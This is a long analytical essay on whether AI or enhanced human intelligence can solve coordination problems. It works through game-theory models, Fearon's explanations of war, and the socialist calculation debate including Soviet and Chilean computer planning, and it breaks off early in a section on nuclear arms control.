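# Whether AI or Enhanced Humans Can Solve Coordination Problems, and the Record of Long-Term Planning

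## What a coordination problem is and how better thinking might help

A coordination problem arises when people or states would all do better by acting together but may fail to because each chooses alone. Two rival powers can both end up poorer and less safe because neither dares to stop building weapons. Every country benefits from a stable climate, but each would prefer that the others pay for it. Some economists reserve the term for cases where all parties want the same thing and only need to align their actions. The broader sense also includes cases where each party can gain by cheating, such as arms races.

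Some writers think more intelligence would help people solve coordination problems. It could come from cognitive enhancement, which means raising people's mental abilities through drugs, genetic selection, devices or other means. It could also come from AI, which could forecast, advise, draft compromises or check whether parties keep their word. Sceptics answer that people usually fail to act together because their interests clash or because they don't trust each other, and that cleverer people with the same interests and suspicions would fail in the same way. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show where the two sides disagree.

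### Three games

The most famous model is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm or hold back. Higher numbers are better, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 1 by arming and 0 by holding back. So A arms whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back. Game theorists label the four payoffs T for the temptation to cheat (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the punishment of mutual defection (1) and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S has this structure.

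The players in this story aren't missing any facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. A smarter player would also arm, perhaps sooner.

The stag hunt looks similar but works quite differently. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone.

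| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **A hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Here a hunter gains nothing by cheating a loyal partner, since a shared stag hunt is worth 4 to him and hunting hare is worth only 3. But he may doubt that his partner will turn up. If A thinks B will turn up with probability q, hunting stag is worth 4q on average and hunting hare is worth 3 for certain, so A should hunt stag only when q is above 75 percent. Cooperation is harder in larger groups. If a hunt needs ten people and each of the other nine turns up with probability 95 percent, independently of the rest, the chance that all nine appear is about 63 percent. That is below the 75 percent threshold, so a sensible hunter goes after hare.

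Free riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it, is what the prisoner's dilemma turns into when the group is large. Take 100 households with $10 each. Whatever they pay into a common fund triples in value, and all 100 then share it equally, payers and non-payers alike. One household's result looks like this:

| | The other 99 all pay | None of the other 99 pay |
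|---|---|---|
| **The household pays** | $30.00 | $0.30 |
| **The household keeps its $10** | $39.70 | $10.00 |

In a group of 100, a $10 payment creates $30 of value, of which 30 cents comes back to the payer. In a group of four, the payer would get back $7.50 and so sacrifice much less. This is the usual reason for thinking that free riding is a worse problem in large groups. The economists Brennan and Brooks dispute this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In their more realistic version of the problem, the incentive to free ride grows with the number of people who already pay and does not depend on the size of the group.

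How much thinking and talking can help depends on which of these games is being played. If the stag hunters move one after the other, the problem disappears, because the second hunter sees the first out after stag and has every reason to join. Moving in turn doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century, with two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the help once his own harvest is in. His neighbour knows this and doesn't help him, so both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

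### When the game repeats

Hume's farmers might do better if they expected to be neighbours for thirty years. Repetition is the standard solution to a prisoner's dilemma, and the condition under which it works has a short derivation.

Suppose both players follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: cooperate until the other side defects once, then defect forever. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. *Repeated Games*, a textbook chapter that uses the same payoffs for two firms bidding against each other, reads δ as the chance that there will be another round at all, which makes the expected number of rounds 1/(1 − δ). A player who keeps cooperating gets R every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets T once and P ever after, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds up if the first sum is at least as large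 as the second, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. At a weight of 0.5, cooperating and cheating are each worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating 14, while at 0.2, cooperating is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) reaches the same condition with the payoffs rescaled so that T is 1 and P is 0.

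The formula rests on assumptions that often fail in real cases. Each player has to see what the other did. In arms control, checking whether the parties are keeping an agreement is called verification, and it is hard both technically and politically. The threat to stop cooperating also has to be believable. Even when the condition is met, cooperation isn't guaranteed, because permanent mutual defection is also stable. At a weight of 0.9, two players who both use grim trigger get 30 each, and two who always defect get 10 each. A defector who meets a grim-trigger player gets 14 and leaves the other with 9. These payoffs form a stag hunt, in which a player has no reason to defect if the other will cooperate, but may doubt that the other will. Patience therefore represents progress, because talk and reputation can help reduce that doubt.

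Better reasoning does not always produce more cooperation. Suppose both players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma know that it will last exactly 100 rounds. No round follows round 100, so both defect in it. Then nothing done in round 99 can affect round 100, so both defect there as well, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Perfect reasoners who know each other to be perfect reasoners therefore never cooperate. Real people don't behave like this. They generally play long games of known length much as they play open-ended ones, until the last few rounds. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American military research institute, got two colleagues to play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the colleagues did not settle into constant defection.

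This argument probably shouldn't carry much weight. It fails if either player slightly doubts the other's rationality, or even suspects that the other has such doubts, and cooperating for most of the game can then be rational. Still, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a little unfortunate that these explanations attribute our ability to cooperate to gaps in knowledge or ability instead of to some extra capacity. At the least, the theory does not guarantee that smarter players will generally do better together.

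### Why costly conflicts happen anyway

A war or a long strike destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. The central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) is why two sides who know this in advance don't avoid the losses by agreeing, before they fight, on roughly the division that fighting would produce.

In a simple model of war, states A and B dispute a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would inflict losses of c_A on A and c_B on B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B, so both do better with any settlement that gives A a share between p − c_A and p + c_B. For example, if A would win with probability 0.7 and the losses would be 0.10 for A and 0.15 for B, war is worth 0.60 to A and 0.15 to B. A should accept any share above 0.60, and B should accept any settlement that leaves it more than 0.15, so both prefer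 a deal that gives A between 0.60 and 0.85. The width of this range is the sum of the two losses, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

This result needs only the mild assumptions that there is some true chance of victory, neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize. It also shows that some popular explanations of war are insufficient. For example, no world government exists to stop states from fighting, but that doesn't explain why they pass up a bargain that both would prefer.

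Fearon finds three logically coherent explanations for war. He thinks the weakest is that some prizes, such as a throne, can't be divided. States can usually pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Alaska from Russia, or bring other issues into the deal. They can also award an indivisible prize by lottery, as Mafia families have apparently done with construction contracts.

A more serious obstacle is private information, meaning facts that one side knows and has reason to hide or misstate, such as the quality of its army or how much it is willing to suffer. If B in the example wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.4, B values war at 0.45 and will concede at most 0.55. A still insists on 0.60, so no deal is possible. If A tells B how strong it is, B has little reason to believe it, because looking strong gets A a better bargain and A would say the same thing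 even if it were weak.

The last explanation is a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides would like fails because one side can't be trusted to keep it later. Hume's farmers had this problem. A state whose power is growing has it too, because it can promise restraint today but can't bind itself to keep that promise once it is stronger.

Fearon distinguishes three reasons why two governments may disagree about who would win a war. Emotion or nationalist rhetoric may have biased them, their analysts may have reached different conclusions because war is complicated, or one government may know something the other doesn't. Better thinking should reduce the disagreements that come from bias and complexity, but it helps much less when one side is working to keep a secret. Fearon deliberately leaves out leaders who benefit from a war while their citizens suffer for it, though he thinks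 such cases are very important in practice. Better thinking may not prevent these wars, because such a leader may already understand the situation perfectly.

### Four obstacles

These models provide a checklist of four things that can stop people from acting together. A real failure often involves more than one.

| Obstacle | What it looks like | Can better thinking remove it directly? |
|---|---|---|
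| Ignorance | Nobody knows what is causing the harm, or what would stop it | Often, unless someone is hiding the facts |
| Conflicting interests | The remedy leaves some parties worse off, or each gains by letting others pay | No, though it may turn up a trade |
| Lack of commitment | Everyone likes the deal and nobody can rely on it | No |
| Lack of accepted authority | No person or body has a recognised right to decide and to make the decision stick | No |

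Of the four obstacles in the table, better thinking can directly overcome only ignorance, but it might weaken the other three indirectly. People have used their intelligence to invent inspection schemes, deposits that a cheater forfeits, side payments, courts and voting rules, and better minds or machines might invent more such devices. The parties would still have to adopt them, and those who gain from the present arrangement have reasons not to.

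### The hope and the reply

In *Smart Policy*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Rebecca Roache (2009) argue for treating mental ability as a public good. They define cognitive enhancement broadly enough to include schooling, caffeine, the World Wide Web and academic peer review, and they want governments to fund research on enhancers and license drugs that improve healthy people. They make modest claims for the drugs of their day, which typically raised scores on a laboratory task by 10 to 20 percent, with unclear effects outside the laboratory. Their only evidence on cooperation is that people with higher cognitive ability cooperate more often in prisoner's dilemma experiments. The rest of their argument concerns health, safety, schooling and economic gain, and they do not promise that enhancement would end arms races.

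Better thinking might also come from making groups more intelligent, rather than individuals. Sandberg (2014), in *Smarter policymaking through improved collective cognition*, treats policymaking as thinking that many people do together, and looks to crowdsourcing, reputation systems and prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts) to bring in knowledge that officials lack. Yang and Sandberg (2022), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, argue that the prisoner's dilemma is too narrow a frame because it focuses on a few players with set rules and on what goes wrong. They cite experiments in which some small groups outperformed others across very different tasks, with a single factor accounting for 43 percent of the variation. How members interacted, such as whether they spoke for roughly equal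 turns, mattered more than their individual IQs. If that holds for governments, improving how officials work together should come before making each one smarter.

Yang and Sandberg go further and call conflicting interests a resource. In their example, each fish in a school senses its own patch of water and prefers its own direction, and the school steers better than any single fish could. This is a good example of pooling information. But no fish gains by misleading the others, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma gains by defecting. Their argument is therefore strong when the problem is a lack of information, but rather weak when someone has an incentive to defect.

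The most recent statement is *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (2026), from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with social impact. It separates tools for knowing what is true, such as AI fact-checkers and forecasting systems, from tools for acting together. An AI negotiator might simulate thousands of hours of bargaining and find a deal that people would have missed. AI monitoring might check compliance impartially, and controlled information-sharing might let each side look for one specific threat without opening all its files to the other. This is a better answer to the sceptics than a general appeal to intelligence, because the tools address private information and commitment problems, and 80,000 Hours cites Fearon on both. The organisation also cautions that the field is immature and that the tools could help people who mean harm, and for now it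 would like to see perhaps a few hundred more people working on them. Part of its optimism rests on a guess that truly malicious actors are uncommon. That may well be right, but ordinary self-interest is enough to create a prisoner's dilemma.

The sceptical reply appeared the same year in Dror Poleg's newsletter on technology and the economy. Poleg argues that in many cases, whether in traffic, housing or public health, we already know what to do but lack trust, legitimacy, incentives and consent. His example is a city in which every car drives itself brilliantly. Each car still takes the fastest route for its own passenger, cutting through side streets and edging into junctions, so the jams remain. A system that assigned routes and speeds to every car could clear them, but it would make some passengers wait so that others could move, and passengers would have to accept that.

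*Smart Policy* contains an example that supports Poleg's argument better than his own traffic example does. When Bostrom and Roache wrote the paper, iodine deficiency affected about two billion people, and affected populations averaged 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points below others. Iodised salt prevents the deficiency for about five cents per person per year. Bostrom and Roache called it scandalous that nobody had solved the problem. People knew how to prevent the deficiency cheaply, but that knowledge had not been enough to get iodised salt to everyone who needed it.

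Yet Poleg illustrates his claim more than he proves it. "We know how to build more housing" may be true only of the engineering, since working out a reform that the losing side will accept also takes knowledge. He also concedes that AI may be able to coordinate, persuade, monitor and enforce on a scale that no human institution has managed. Supporters of such tools acknowledge limits too. *AI for Human Cooperation*, a Cooperative AI Foundation course unit on using AI for such problems, warns students that a tool's adoption and legitimacy are challenges separate from its technical abilities. It remains disputed how often ignorance was the deciding obstacle, and whether new tools can overcome the other three obstacles when some of the parties don't want them to.

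Nine cases, some historical and some current, bear on whether better thinking can help solve coordination problems. Attempts to plan an economy by computer are the closest to a pure test of calculation, since their designers hoped that enough data and processing power could do what markets do. Nuclear arms control tests whether rivals who understand a shared danger can also rely on each other's promises. Ozone depletion and climate change are paired because both are threats to the atmosphere, but the costs of acting on them are very different. Floods and pandemics show what governments do with a warning once they have it. Long-range forecasts, which look ten or more years ahead, test how far skill can reduce ignorance about the future, if at all. Experiments on intelligence and cooperation test the claim that Bostrom and Roache relied on. Trials of AI mediators, which draft statements or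 proposals for people who disagree, test whether a machine can find common ground that people missed. Work on AI systems that negotiate and enforce agreements examines whether a machine can also ensure that agreements are kept. The last case is whether laws and institutions can keep up if AI makes everything else move faster.

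## Planning an economy by computer

An economy is probably the largest coordination problem people deal with every day. Someone has to decide how much steel goes into tractors and how much into saucepans, and millions of such decisions have to fit together. Market economies coordinate these decisions mostly through prices, while the Soviet Union relied on planning offices. From the 1950s, some economists and engineers hoped that computers would let those offices do the job well. Their effort was the first large attempt to solve a social coordination problem with more computation.

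### The socialist calculation debate

The argument over whether planning could work began in Vienna after the First World War. Otto Neurath thought the war had shown that a government could run a complex economy, perhaps even without money. His colleague Ludwig von Mises disagreed in 1920, for reasons the economist Lynne Kiesling sets out in Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation*. If the state owns every mine, machine and plot of land, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market prices. A planner choosing between steel and concrete for a bridge then cannot tell which would take more away from other things people want. Mises accepted the socialists' aim of raising living standards but denied that they could compare costs rationally.

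Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, answered in the 1930s that a planning board could supply the missing prices itself. It would raise the price of anything that ran short, lower the price of anything that piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand. By the 1960s he thought a computer could find the prices without trial and error. According to Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, he described the market as "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

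Friedrich Hayek replied in a 1945 essay that Lange had assumed away the difficulty of collecting the knowledge a planner needs. Much of the knowledge an economy depends on is local, short-lived and hard to put into words. In an example from the Cosmos Institute, a farmer may know that one corner of a field drains badly, a fact that no planning office records.

*An Agent Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* (Martinelli, 2024) separates two claims that people often confuse, that a planner can't collect the necessary knowledge and that a planner couldn't do the calculations even with it. A faster computer helps with the calculations, but it can't use what the farmer knows unless someone can get that knowledge into the machine. Both claims concern ignorance, the only one of the four obstacles that better thinking can remove directly, so planning ought to be a favourable case for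 people who hope greater intelligence will solve coordination problems.

### Linear programming and shadow prices

In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich stated the planner's problem exactly, using a method now known as linear programming. It finds the plan with the highest total value within the limits on resources, when value and resource use are both weighted sums of the amounts produced. For example, it can calculate how many coats and how many blankets a workshop should make.

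| | One coat | One blanket | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cloth** | 2 metres | 3 metres | 100 metres |
| **Labour** | 4 hours | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| **Value to the planner** | 10 | 5 | |

If the workshop makes x coats and y blankets, the planner wants to maximise 10x + 5y while keeping 2x + 3y ≤ 100 (cloth) and 4x + y ≤ 100 (labour). Making only coats gives 25 coats, worth 250, and leaves half the cloth unused. Making only blankets gives about 33, worth about 167. The best plan is 20 of each, which uses all the cloth and labour and is worth 300.

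With one more hour of labour, the workshop's best plan shifts to 20.3 coats and 19.8 blankets, which raises the total value from 300 to 302, so an hour of labour is worth 2. One more metre of cloth instead raises the total to 301, so a metre is worth 1. Economists call these values shadow prices. At these prices, the inputs for a coat are worth 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10 and those for a blanket are worth 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5, the same values the planner gives to a coat and a blanket.

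Shadow prices let people make local decisions without seeing the whole plan. If a foreman discovers a way to make a blanket with 4 metres of cloth and only a quarter of an hour of labour, the inputs cost 4.50, which is less than the blanket's value of 5, so the workshop should make some blankets that way. This works without anybody owning or trading the cloth, which partly answers Mises. But the shadow prices depend on the values of 10 for a coat and 5 for a blanket, which somebody chose. If the planner valued a blanket at 20, the best plan would be about 33 blankets and no coats, and an extra hour of labour would be worth nothing.

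### How large the sums are

The statistician Cosma Shalizi worked out what the method would have required for the whole Soviet economy. Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, starts from an estimate that the country had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, down to particular types of ball bearing. The best guarantee he could find for solving a linear programme with n variables and m constraints was a number of steps proportional to

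(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error the planner will tolerate. If m and n grow together, the cost grows roughly as n to the power 3.5. A problem a thousand times larger therefore takes about 30 billion times as long. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps, because ε enters only through a logarithm.

In 2012, commercial software could solve a problem with 12 million variables in a few minutes on a desktop machine. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two cities as two products. With a thousand locations, which Shalizi thought very conservative, the plan has 12 billion variables. Even if a computer could solve the smaller problem in one second, the larger one would take 30 billion seconds, or about a thousand years.

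Some Soviet economists hoped to compute only the shadow prices and let enterprises trade at them. As far as anyone knew in 2012, computing those prices was no easier than computing the plan. Planners could also divide the economy into pieces, give each piece its own computer and ignore most of the links between them. Shalizi points out that each computer would then look very much like a firm, and the mismatches between them would look very much like the disorder that socialists blamed on the market.

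The computer scientist Paul Cockshott had already argued that the computation was manageable. His paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a program that starts with a random distribution of stocks, finds the input that limits each industry's output, and moves resources from industries above their targets to industries below them. The number of steps grows only as N log N, where N is the number of industries. On a slow machine, the program balanced a simulated economy of about 3,700 industries in just over 320 seconds. In a follow-up, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), Shalizi objected that Cockshott had solved an easier problem, because Cockshott's program takes the desired outputs as given and allows only one way of making each product. In the workshop example, it would only check whether 20 coats and 20 blankets are feasible,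 after someone else had chosen those quantities and ruled out the foreman's new method. I think Shalizi is right, because Kantorovich invented linear programming to choose between methods.

Shalizi's thousand years now look less forbidding, however. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (Lu and Yang, 2025) describes methods that mostly multiply the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, repeatedly. Graphics processors do this very quickly, whereas the older methods are hard to divide among thousands of small processors. In *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026) used such a method to solve a problem with 13.6 billion variables, more than Shalizi's thousand-year plan had, in 32 minutes on 76 graphics processors.

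The problem was much simpler than planning the Soviet Union, though. Deza and colleagues generated it artificially, with about 2 million constraints and an average of three non-zero coefficients per variable. A national plan would need billions of constraints, one for nearly every product in every place, and Cockshott guessed that a typical product has about a hundred direct inputs. The number of variables isn't a reliable guide to difficulty either, since the same software failed to reach its target on a benchmark problem with only 32 million. Real production also has fixed costs, which linear programming can't represent. For example, a flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel whether it carries one passenger or a hundred. Still, the claim that the calculations are hopelessly large is far weaker than it was in 2012, and it is now a risky basis for the case against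 planning.

### Someone has to choose the goal

Shalizi's other argument is that, however fast the computer is, someone must first decide how many towels a nappy is worth, and do the same for every other pair of products. A company can usually avoid this question by maximising profit, but a planner for the whole economy can't, because the planner sets the prices that determine the profit. Kantorovich avoided it by fixing the proportions in advance, say three nappies to every towel, and maximising output in those proportions, but someone still has to choose them.

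Voting doesn't easily settle the matter. No citizen can compare two plans that each have billions of entries, so people would have to vote on summaries. The planning office would fill in the rest, and in doing so would choose whose wants come first. A dictator has the same difficulty, because no one person has preferences about every type of ball bearing. AI might help by asking millions of people what they want, but it would still have to weigh their answers against each other when they conflict, and those weights would affect the numbers in the bottom row of the table.

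Markets make this choice too, in a way Shalizi dislikes. They count wants only when money backs them, so a rich person's whim can outweigh a poor person's hunger. He prefers something like an idealised Sweden, with planning in limited domains where the data are good and the goal is clear.

### OGAS and Cybersyn

In 1962 Viktor Glushkov, who directed a cybernetics institute in Kyiv, proposed a computer network to manage the Soviet economy. The project became known as OGAS, from the Russian for "all-state automated system". His design had a main centre in Moscow, about 200 centres in other large cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and offices, exchanging data over telephone lines. The CIA set up a special task force on Soviet cybernetics.

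The full network was never built. In 1970 the Politburo, the Communist Party's highest committee, declined to fund it and approved something much smaller. The Cosmos Institute puts the cost of Glushkov's proposal at more than a trillion dollars in today's money, and the leadership did not believe his assurance that it would pay for itself several times over. Ministries had also resisted it. A ministry that controlled its own figures could bargain over its targets and hide its failures, which a common network would have prevented. Ministries went on to build separate computer systems, many of which couldn't exchange data.

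The cost of OGAS, Glushkov's proposed computer network, clearly mattered, but conflicting interests did more to stop it. The network needed the cooperation of organisations that stood to lose from it. Only the Politburo could overrule them, and it chose not to. Whether the computers could have done the calculations had little effect on the outcome. The Cosmos Institute concludes that even the Soviets had lost faith in the planned economy, which seems to me to read too much into a refusal to pay.

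Chile's project was more modest. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government, which was nationalising much of Chilean industry, invited the British management theorist Stafford Beer to design a system for running it. Beer and his Chilean colleagues called the system Cybersyn. Factories sent production figures by telex to Santiago, where a computer checked whether any were outside their normal range. If so, the factory's managers were alerted first and had some time to fix the problem before the alert went to a higher level. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) rightly treats Cybersyn as a feedback system rather than an attempt to compute the best plan for a nation.

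Chile's telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners opposed to Allende went on strike and threatened to cut off supplies of food and fuel. The government used it to find out where goods were short, which roads were open and which trucks were still running, and then sent the trucks where they were most needed. The network worked because the people at both ends already wanted the same thing and lacked only information. It couldn't resolve the dispute with the truck owners, and the strike ended in November after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet.

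The armed forces overthrew Allende in September 1973, and Cybersyn ended with his government. By then Chileans disagreed violently about who should control the economy, so I think the project ended for lack of an accepted authority. Fernández Salguero reports that the historian Eden Medina also stresses Cybersyn's organisational and material limits, along with the political ones. Neither country got far enough to find out whether a computer could plan an economy, mostly for political reasons.

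### The revived argument

Enthusiasm for computerised planning has returned with AI. Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicted in 2016 that data would make the planned economy bigger. In 2023 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote for Project Syndicate that AI may have fundamentally changed the debate Hayek started. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) is the most careful treatment. It turns Hayek's argument into a model and examines what happens to the argument when knowledge can be transferred.

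Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run two cafés in a chain. Each puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, a formula that pays each person according to what they add to every possible team. A manager who owns her café has something to fall back on if talks with headquarters fail, so she has more reason to put in effort. But headquarters can coordinate the two cafés if it owns both.

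Two numbers decide which arrangement is better. The coordination multiplier λ is how many times more valuable a manager's effort becomes when headquarters runs both cafés together. The autonomy parameter α, between 0 and 1, is the share of her effort's value that she could realise alone. Let v be the value of a little more effort by a manager who works with headquarters and has only her own café to work with. If headquarters owns everything, the part of her reward that depends on ownership is λv/6. If she owns her café, it is v/6 + αv/2. Central ownership therefore gives her the stronger incentive when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2, which simplifies to

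λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always works harder when it owns more, so this condition is enough to make central ownership better overall. Central ownership can still be better when the condition fails. If a manager could realise 20 percent of the value alone, the condition holds only if coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. At 50 percent, the threshold is 2.5.

Hayek's argument applies when managers have knowledge that nobody else can hold. An oven is useless to headquarters without the person who knows what to bake in it. If one manager is absent, owning her café adds nothing, so the coordination gain no longer affects incentives and local ownership is always better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then suppose that AI can record and transfer this knowledge. Hayek thought a person on the spot knew more about things like half-filled cargo ships or surplus stock. Walmart's headquarters,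 with sales data from every till, may now know more about surplus stock than a local shopkeeper does. Once managers' knowledge can be transferred, the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again.

They treat the size of the sums separately. Suppose there are N managers and headquarters can process information about only K of them. The condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, a headquarters that can keep track of all 100 needs a multiplier of only about 1.2. One that can track 50 needs 2.4, and one that can track 10 needs 12. AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can track, so it lowers the multiplier that central control needs.

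Their evidence comes mostly from American retail. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. Between 1977 and 2007 the share of retail sales and employment in single-shop businesses fell from about a half to a third. The four largest firms' share of the retail sector has risen from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. They also cite research finding that firms that invest more in information technology grow larger.

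This evidence fits the model but is a weak test of it. Nearly all of it predates the kind of AI the model is about, and big chains also gained from cheap imports and bargaining power over suppliers. A large firm can leave many decisions to its branches, so a few firms having most of the sales doesn't prove that headquarters makes most of the decisions. Mrs. Fields is better evidence on that point, but it is only one company. Unlike a national planner, all of these firms also have a profit to maximise and rivals who punish their mistakes.

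Brynjolfsson and Hitzig list several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge may never fit into a database, especially knowledge about rare situations. Signals take time to travel, which is why a rover on Mars has to make its own decisions. Unforeseen events leave gaps in any contract, even one between machines, so a local AI may need the right to act on its own. Competition law can stop firms from merging, privacy law can keep data apart, and people may want a human judge or pilot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy, though they acknowledge that local decisions may be better in turbulent periods.

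The economist Avi Goldfarb is less certain that AI will favour the centre. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, he notes that a franchise's headquarters has much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, such as how to run marketing and supply chains, while the branch follows a manual. AI could give that knowledge to the branch, and a restaurant owner who can forecast demand as well as a chain does may not need the chain. He adds that one person with AI may do the work of a department, and that AI may spread as quickly as the internet did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that knowledge could also flow outwards but expect coordination to favour the centre. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of decision rights within a firm can support conclusions about socialism. I agree, because a model of when a café chain should own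 its cafés is little help in deciding what a whole country should maximise.

### Prices, lies and power

Hayek's defenders reply that the revived argument misunderstands what prices do. Zou (2025), in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, accepts that AI strengthens the case for planning inside firms and governments, but argues that much economic knowledge arises only when people act and compete. The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can’t Calculate* describes prices as guesses about value, which a shop makes in advance and then checks against its revenue. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument about tacit and local knowledge in July 2026, in a statement that DBx (2026) quoted on the blog Café Hayek.

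The Cosmos Institute uses the Walkman as its example. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched it anyway in 1979. People came to want it partly because it existed, so no amount of earlier data would have revealed the demand. This is a good argument against planning from a fixed list of wants, but it is less clear that discovering new wants requires a market. Morita overruled his own company from the top, and a planning office could in principle run thousands of such experiments and drop the failures. The office would need a reason to try odd ideas and a reliable way to learn which had failed. Shalizi thought some alternative to the market might do this as well, but he knew of no proposal for one.

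The Cosmos Institute's predictions about what AI can't learn are less convincing. It argues that a model could never match a bank manager who senses that a borrower is hiding something. But it also reports that Michael Polanyi, the philosopher most associated with tacit knowledge, used driving as an example of a skill that theory couldn't replace, and cars now drive themselves.

Misreporting seems to me a more serious problem than tacit knowledge. A factory manager who expects a target based on his capacity has an incentive to understate it. Suppose the workshop in the example has 100 hours of labour but reports 80. Even with no error in its calculation, the computer then calls for 14 coats and 24 blankets, worth 260 instead of 300, and the workshop has 20 hours to spare. Fearon identified this kind of private information as a cause of war, and Shalizi saw no good mathematical way to deal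 with it. Cameras and sensors could catch some of the misreporting, but Zou warns that comprehensive planning would then bring surveillance, and that managers would learn to satisfy whatever the planners measured.

Fernández Salguero's paper shows how hard it is to test these claims by simulation. It compares a planner with two versions of a market in an artificial economy of 150 sectors. The planner's average loss, a score that combines unmet needs, inequality, corruption and other harms, was 0.10, against 0.31 for the ordinary market and 0.27 for an improved one. But Fernández Salguero acknowledges that the design favours the planner. The planner knows which inputs each sector needs while the firms don't use that information, about 41 percent of sectors in a typical run have no firm, and the program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero. Given this design, the planner's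 lower loss is weak evidence about real economies.

If planners did solve the problems of knowledge and honesty, whoever controlled the system would hold a great deal of power. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that firms that dominate an economy can lobby more effectively, and if they also run the AI systems through which people get their news, they can influence what the public knows. People whose skills matter less may also invest less in education, which could weaken democracy over time. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends more on whether the people in control are accountable to anyone than on centralisation itself. Zou would rather keep planning inside a competitive market, so that no one has a monopoly on what society knows. Goldfarb's more decentralised future would distribute power more widely, but he acknowledges that it would also give many more people access to tools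 for cyberattacks and advanced weapons.

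## International control of nuclear weapons

A few very able people knew most of the important facts about nuclear weapons before any government did, whereas economic planners lacked facts that nobody could easily collect. These people spent years trying to get first scientists and then states to act together on what they knew. Their efforts are therefore a good test of what foresight can achieve when ignorance is not the main obstacle.

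### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If an atom that absorbed one neutron released two, each reaction could set off two more, and the energy would grow explosively. He patented the idea and offered it to the British government so that it would stay secret. The War Office refused in October 1935, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, but the Admiralty accepted a few months later.

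Jonah Sinick, who researched past attempts at long-range planning on behalf of MIRI, an AI risk research institute, doubted that the patent shows much foresight. He argued that it was obvious that anything releasing a huge amount of concentrated energy could serve as a weapon, and that a Jewish refugee would not want the Nazis to have it. He would have been more impressed if Szilard had kept the patent secret when the Nazi regime was still years away.

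Sinick seems to be right about the patent, and its physics is another reason for doubt. At the time, nobody had discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms that makes a bomb possible. Szilard knew of no element that would work, and he relied partly on kinds of neutron that nobody had observed. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, then changed his mind a month later, after hearing about fission.

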